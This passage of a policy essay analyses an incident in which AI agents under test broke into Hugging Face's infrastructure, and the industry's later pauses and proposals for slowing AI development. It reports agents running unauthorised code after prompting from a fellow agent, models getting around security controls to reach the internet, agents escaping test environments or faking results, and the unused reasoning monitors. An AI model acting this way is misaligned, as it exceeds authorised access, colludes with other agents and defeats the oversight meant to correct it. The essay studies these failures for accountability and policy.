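Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so after a fellow agent posted "GO". Copies of the same model therefore behaved very differently depending on what they had read, which makes it hard to predict how a group of agents will behave from tests of a single agent.

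Missing safeguards are the other main explanation. When OpenAI later added the instructions and controls from its customer version, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI produced these findings in hindsight, and METR did not check them. But if they are even roughly right, the same models with ordinary precautions would probably have done much less harm.

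IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more weight on management, citing gaps in monitoring and governance and warning signs that OpenAI missed. The dates support this, since sixty days passed between the first note, on 12 May, and the break-in. As at Dhahran and Three Mile Island, somebody saw the problem early, but the people in charge did not use the warning to prevent the accident.

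The incident is nevertheless the best example of interactive complexity in AI so far. The shared server, the impossible tasks, the persistent model and the relaxed safeguards each had an innocent explanation. Two connections between them were especially hard to foresee. Agents in separate tests could affect one another through a server that existed only to supply software. OpenAI had also trained the model during the weeks when agents were misusing the server, so the model may have learned habits from a fault in one activity and brought them to another.

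#### What part competition played

OpenAI does not mention competition among the causes, but it would probably have left it out even if it had played a part. Some hints suggest that it did. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after taking a compromised server offline. It also said that tightening its controls afterwards came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", and a company with close rivals has a reason to put off such measures.

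Other facts make competition a less likely cause. OpenAI did not intend to release the model that led the attack, so no launch date depended on it. The company had already paid for its monitoring software and used it on many training runs. A developer without rivals could also have failed to pass a warning from one team to another, as the US Army did.

The outside investigation cannot settle the matter, because it mostly covered the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response. METR's researchers spent six days at the company and often had to use unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators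 influenced some judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has after an air crash. Such access matters a great deal for judging the role of competition. Investigators learned from internal records obtained by Congress that Boeing was anxious about Airbus and simulator training. Somebody would have to read OpenAI staff's messages from those days to learn why they let the tests continue in June and restarted them in July.

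METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The problem is therefore not limited to one company, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tasks the agents completed.

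### Companies that stopped

AI developers can still show restraint under competition, as OpenAI did when it paused training. After the intrusion, it suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, for the latest models it intended to release. The pause lasted two weeks, Axios reported, and OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after one got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. The company says this hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal.

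These decisions count against the strongest version of the argument, in which no competitor can stop, but they fit a weaker version quite well. OpenAI's two training pauses each followed an incident, and despite the first pause the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than two months after the attack. The decision on GPT-6.1 is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a planned product on the basis of its own tests.

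In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up, and that commercial incentives could lead to a race to the bottom. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed almost immediately, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, also supported him. These statements did not commit any of the three to a limit on speed.

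On 30 November, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January to improve its security and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). Amodei writes in his second essay that no incident prompted the delay, and he calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A company that is three months ahead would give up nearly half its lead in six weeks.

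The real loss is probably smaller. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the lost time. The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and dealt with over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. Companies racing each other tend to postpone this kind of work, which in Lehman's account keeps software from growing ever more complex. Outsiders don't know how serious the weaknesses were, so they cannot tell how much safer the company has become.

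The delay seems at odds with Anthropic's February policy, which said the company could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Nine months later, it slowed down on its own anyway. Anthropic has given up an obligation but can still choose to hold back, so rivals have only its word on whether it will do so next time.

### Rules for every company

Both companies now want rules that also bind their competitors. Anthropic has started an experimental 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research that makes later models more capable. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of the same article, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days. He compares the measure to the control rods that slow down a nuclear reactor, because new models could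 otherwise speed up the development of their successors.

A waiting period gives people time to notice a fault, but it does not make them act. OpenAI's agents first left notes for one another 60 days before they broke into Hugging Face. That is about as long as the shorter of the waiting periods Amodei proposed.

Amodei also wants limits on the pace of development. The law could cap the computing power that companies use to improve models, or forbid them to train or release a model above a certain capability until they have suitable safeguards. He prefers the second option. It resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's sense, since capability would have to wait for safety knowledge. But it requires a regulator to measure both, and METR can no longer measure the strongest models reliably with its current tasks.

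OpenAI's proposal has the same weakness. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested on the same day that AI should exceed human intelligence only up to a limit that would rise as safety methods improved. To track how clever models are, OpenAI plans to publish their perplexity, a measure of how well they predict the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare, according to UA.News. Amodei would let a government agency ban dangerous models, whereas OpenAI did not specify the government's role or the consequences for companies that broke the rules.

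Companies have already made a much weaker joint agreement with the US government. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and check their alignment, have an internal team make sure these controls work, hire an independent outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and does not require the companies to publish their auditors' findings.

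Such audits could still prevent accidents. An auditor at OpenAI in June might have asked why the monitoring software was not running on the riskiest tests. But in Gan's model, companies respond to lower danger by going faster, which cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the benefit of more productive safety research. This estimate depends on the same illustrative assumptions as Gan's other figures. Like the hotline of 1963, the accord requires little sacrifice, which helps to explain why six competitors were willing to sign it.

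### Who would gain from a slower race

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, signed the accord but does not agree that the industry needs to slow down. His company sells the chips that AI runs on, and it would get fewer orders if developers built fewer new models. Critics suspect that Anthropic also has a financial motive. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, accused it in 2025 of frightening the public to get rules that would protect it from competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down would suit the leading laboratories, because each new generation of models costs far more than the last and investors would see a clearer route to profit if spending stopped growing.

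The timing gives these critics some support. Anthropic had sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and its share price rose by 16 per cent on the day it announced the delay. Investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster. However, a broker recommended the shares on the same day and they joined a major index, so the rise does not reliably measure how investors viewed the delay.

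A selfish motive would not make the proposal wrong. In the models of racing, companies gain from a common limit because it spares them a contest that endangers them all. The suspicion matters more for the proposal's details. Amodei wants the rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but would let a regulator decide which companies those are. That decision could determine whether small companies and makers of freely available models have to comply. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress became public, and one of the company's leading lobbyists promised changes, particularly on whether federal rules would override state laws. In November, Amodei wrote that states should be free to set stricter rules.

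The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture. He argues that companies usually capture regulators slowly, over years of closed meetings, and that business loses power over an issue as voters come to care about it. The public is already wary of AI and is watching the debate. Tabarrok's general rule is reasonable, but much of the detail of any AI law will still depend on technical definitions that few voters will read.

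Other critics think that Anthropic is doing too little. Amodei argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top". When recruits turn down other companies and tell them that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he says, those companies often become more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this example but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to do the same. He believes that even the industry's best practices are inadequate, so spreading them does not justify speeding up the race. He adds that a company could set a good example without leading the race.

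Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might also break the law, since competition authorities could treat the agreement as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A limit set by the government would largely avoid the problem, but President Trump has been sceptical of calls to slow down.
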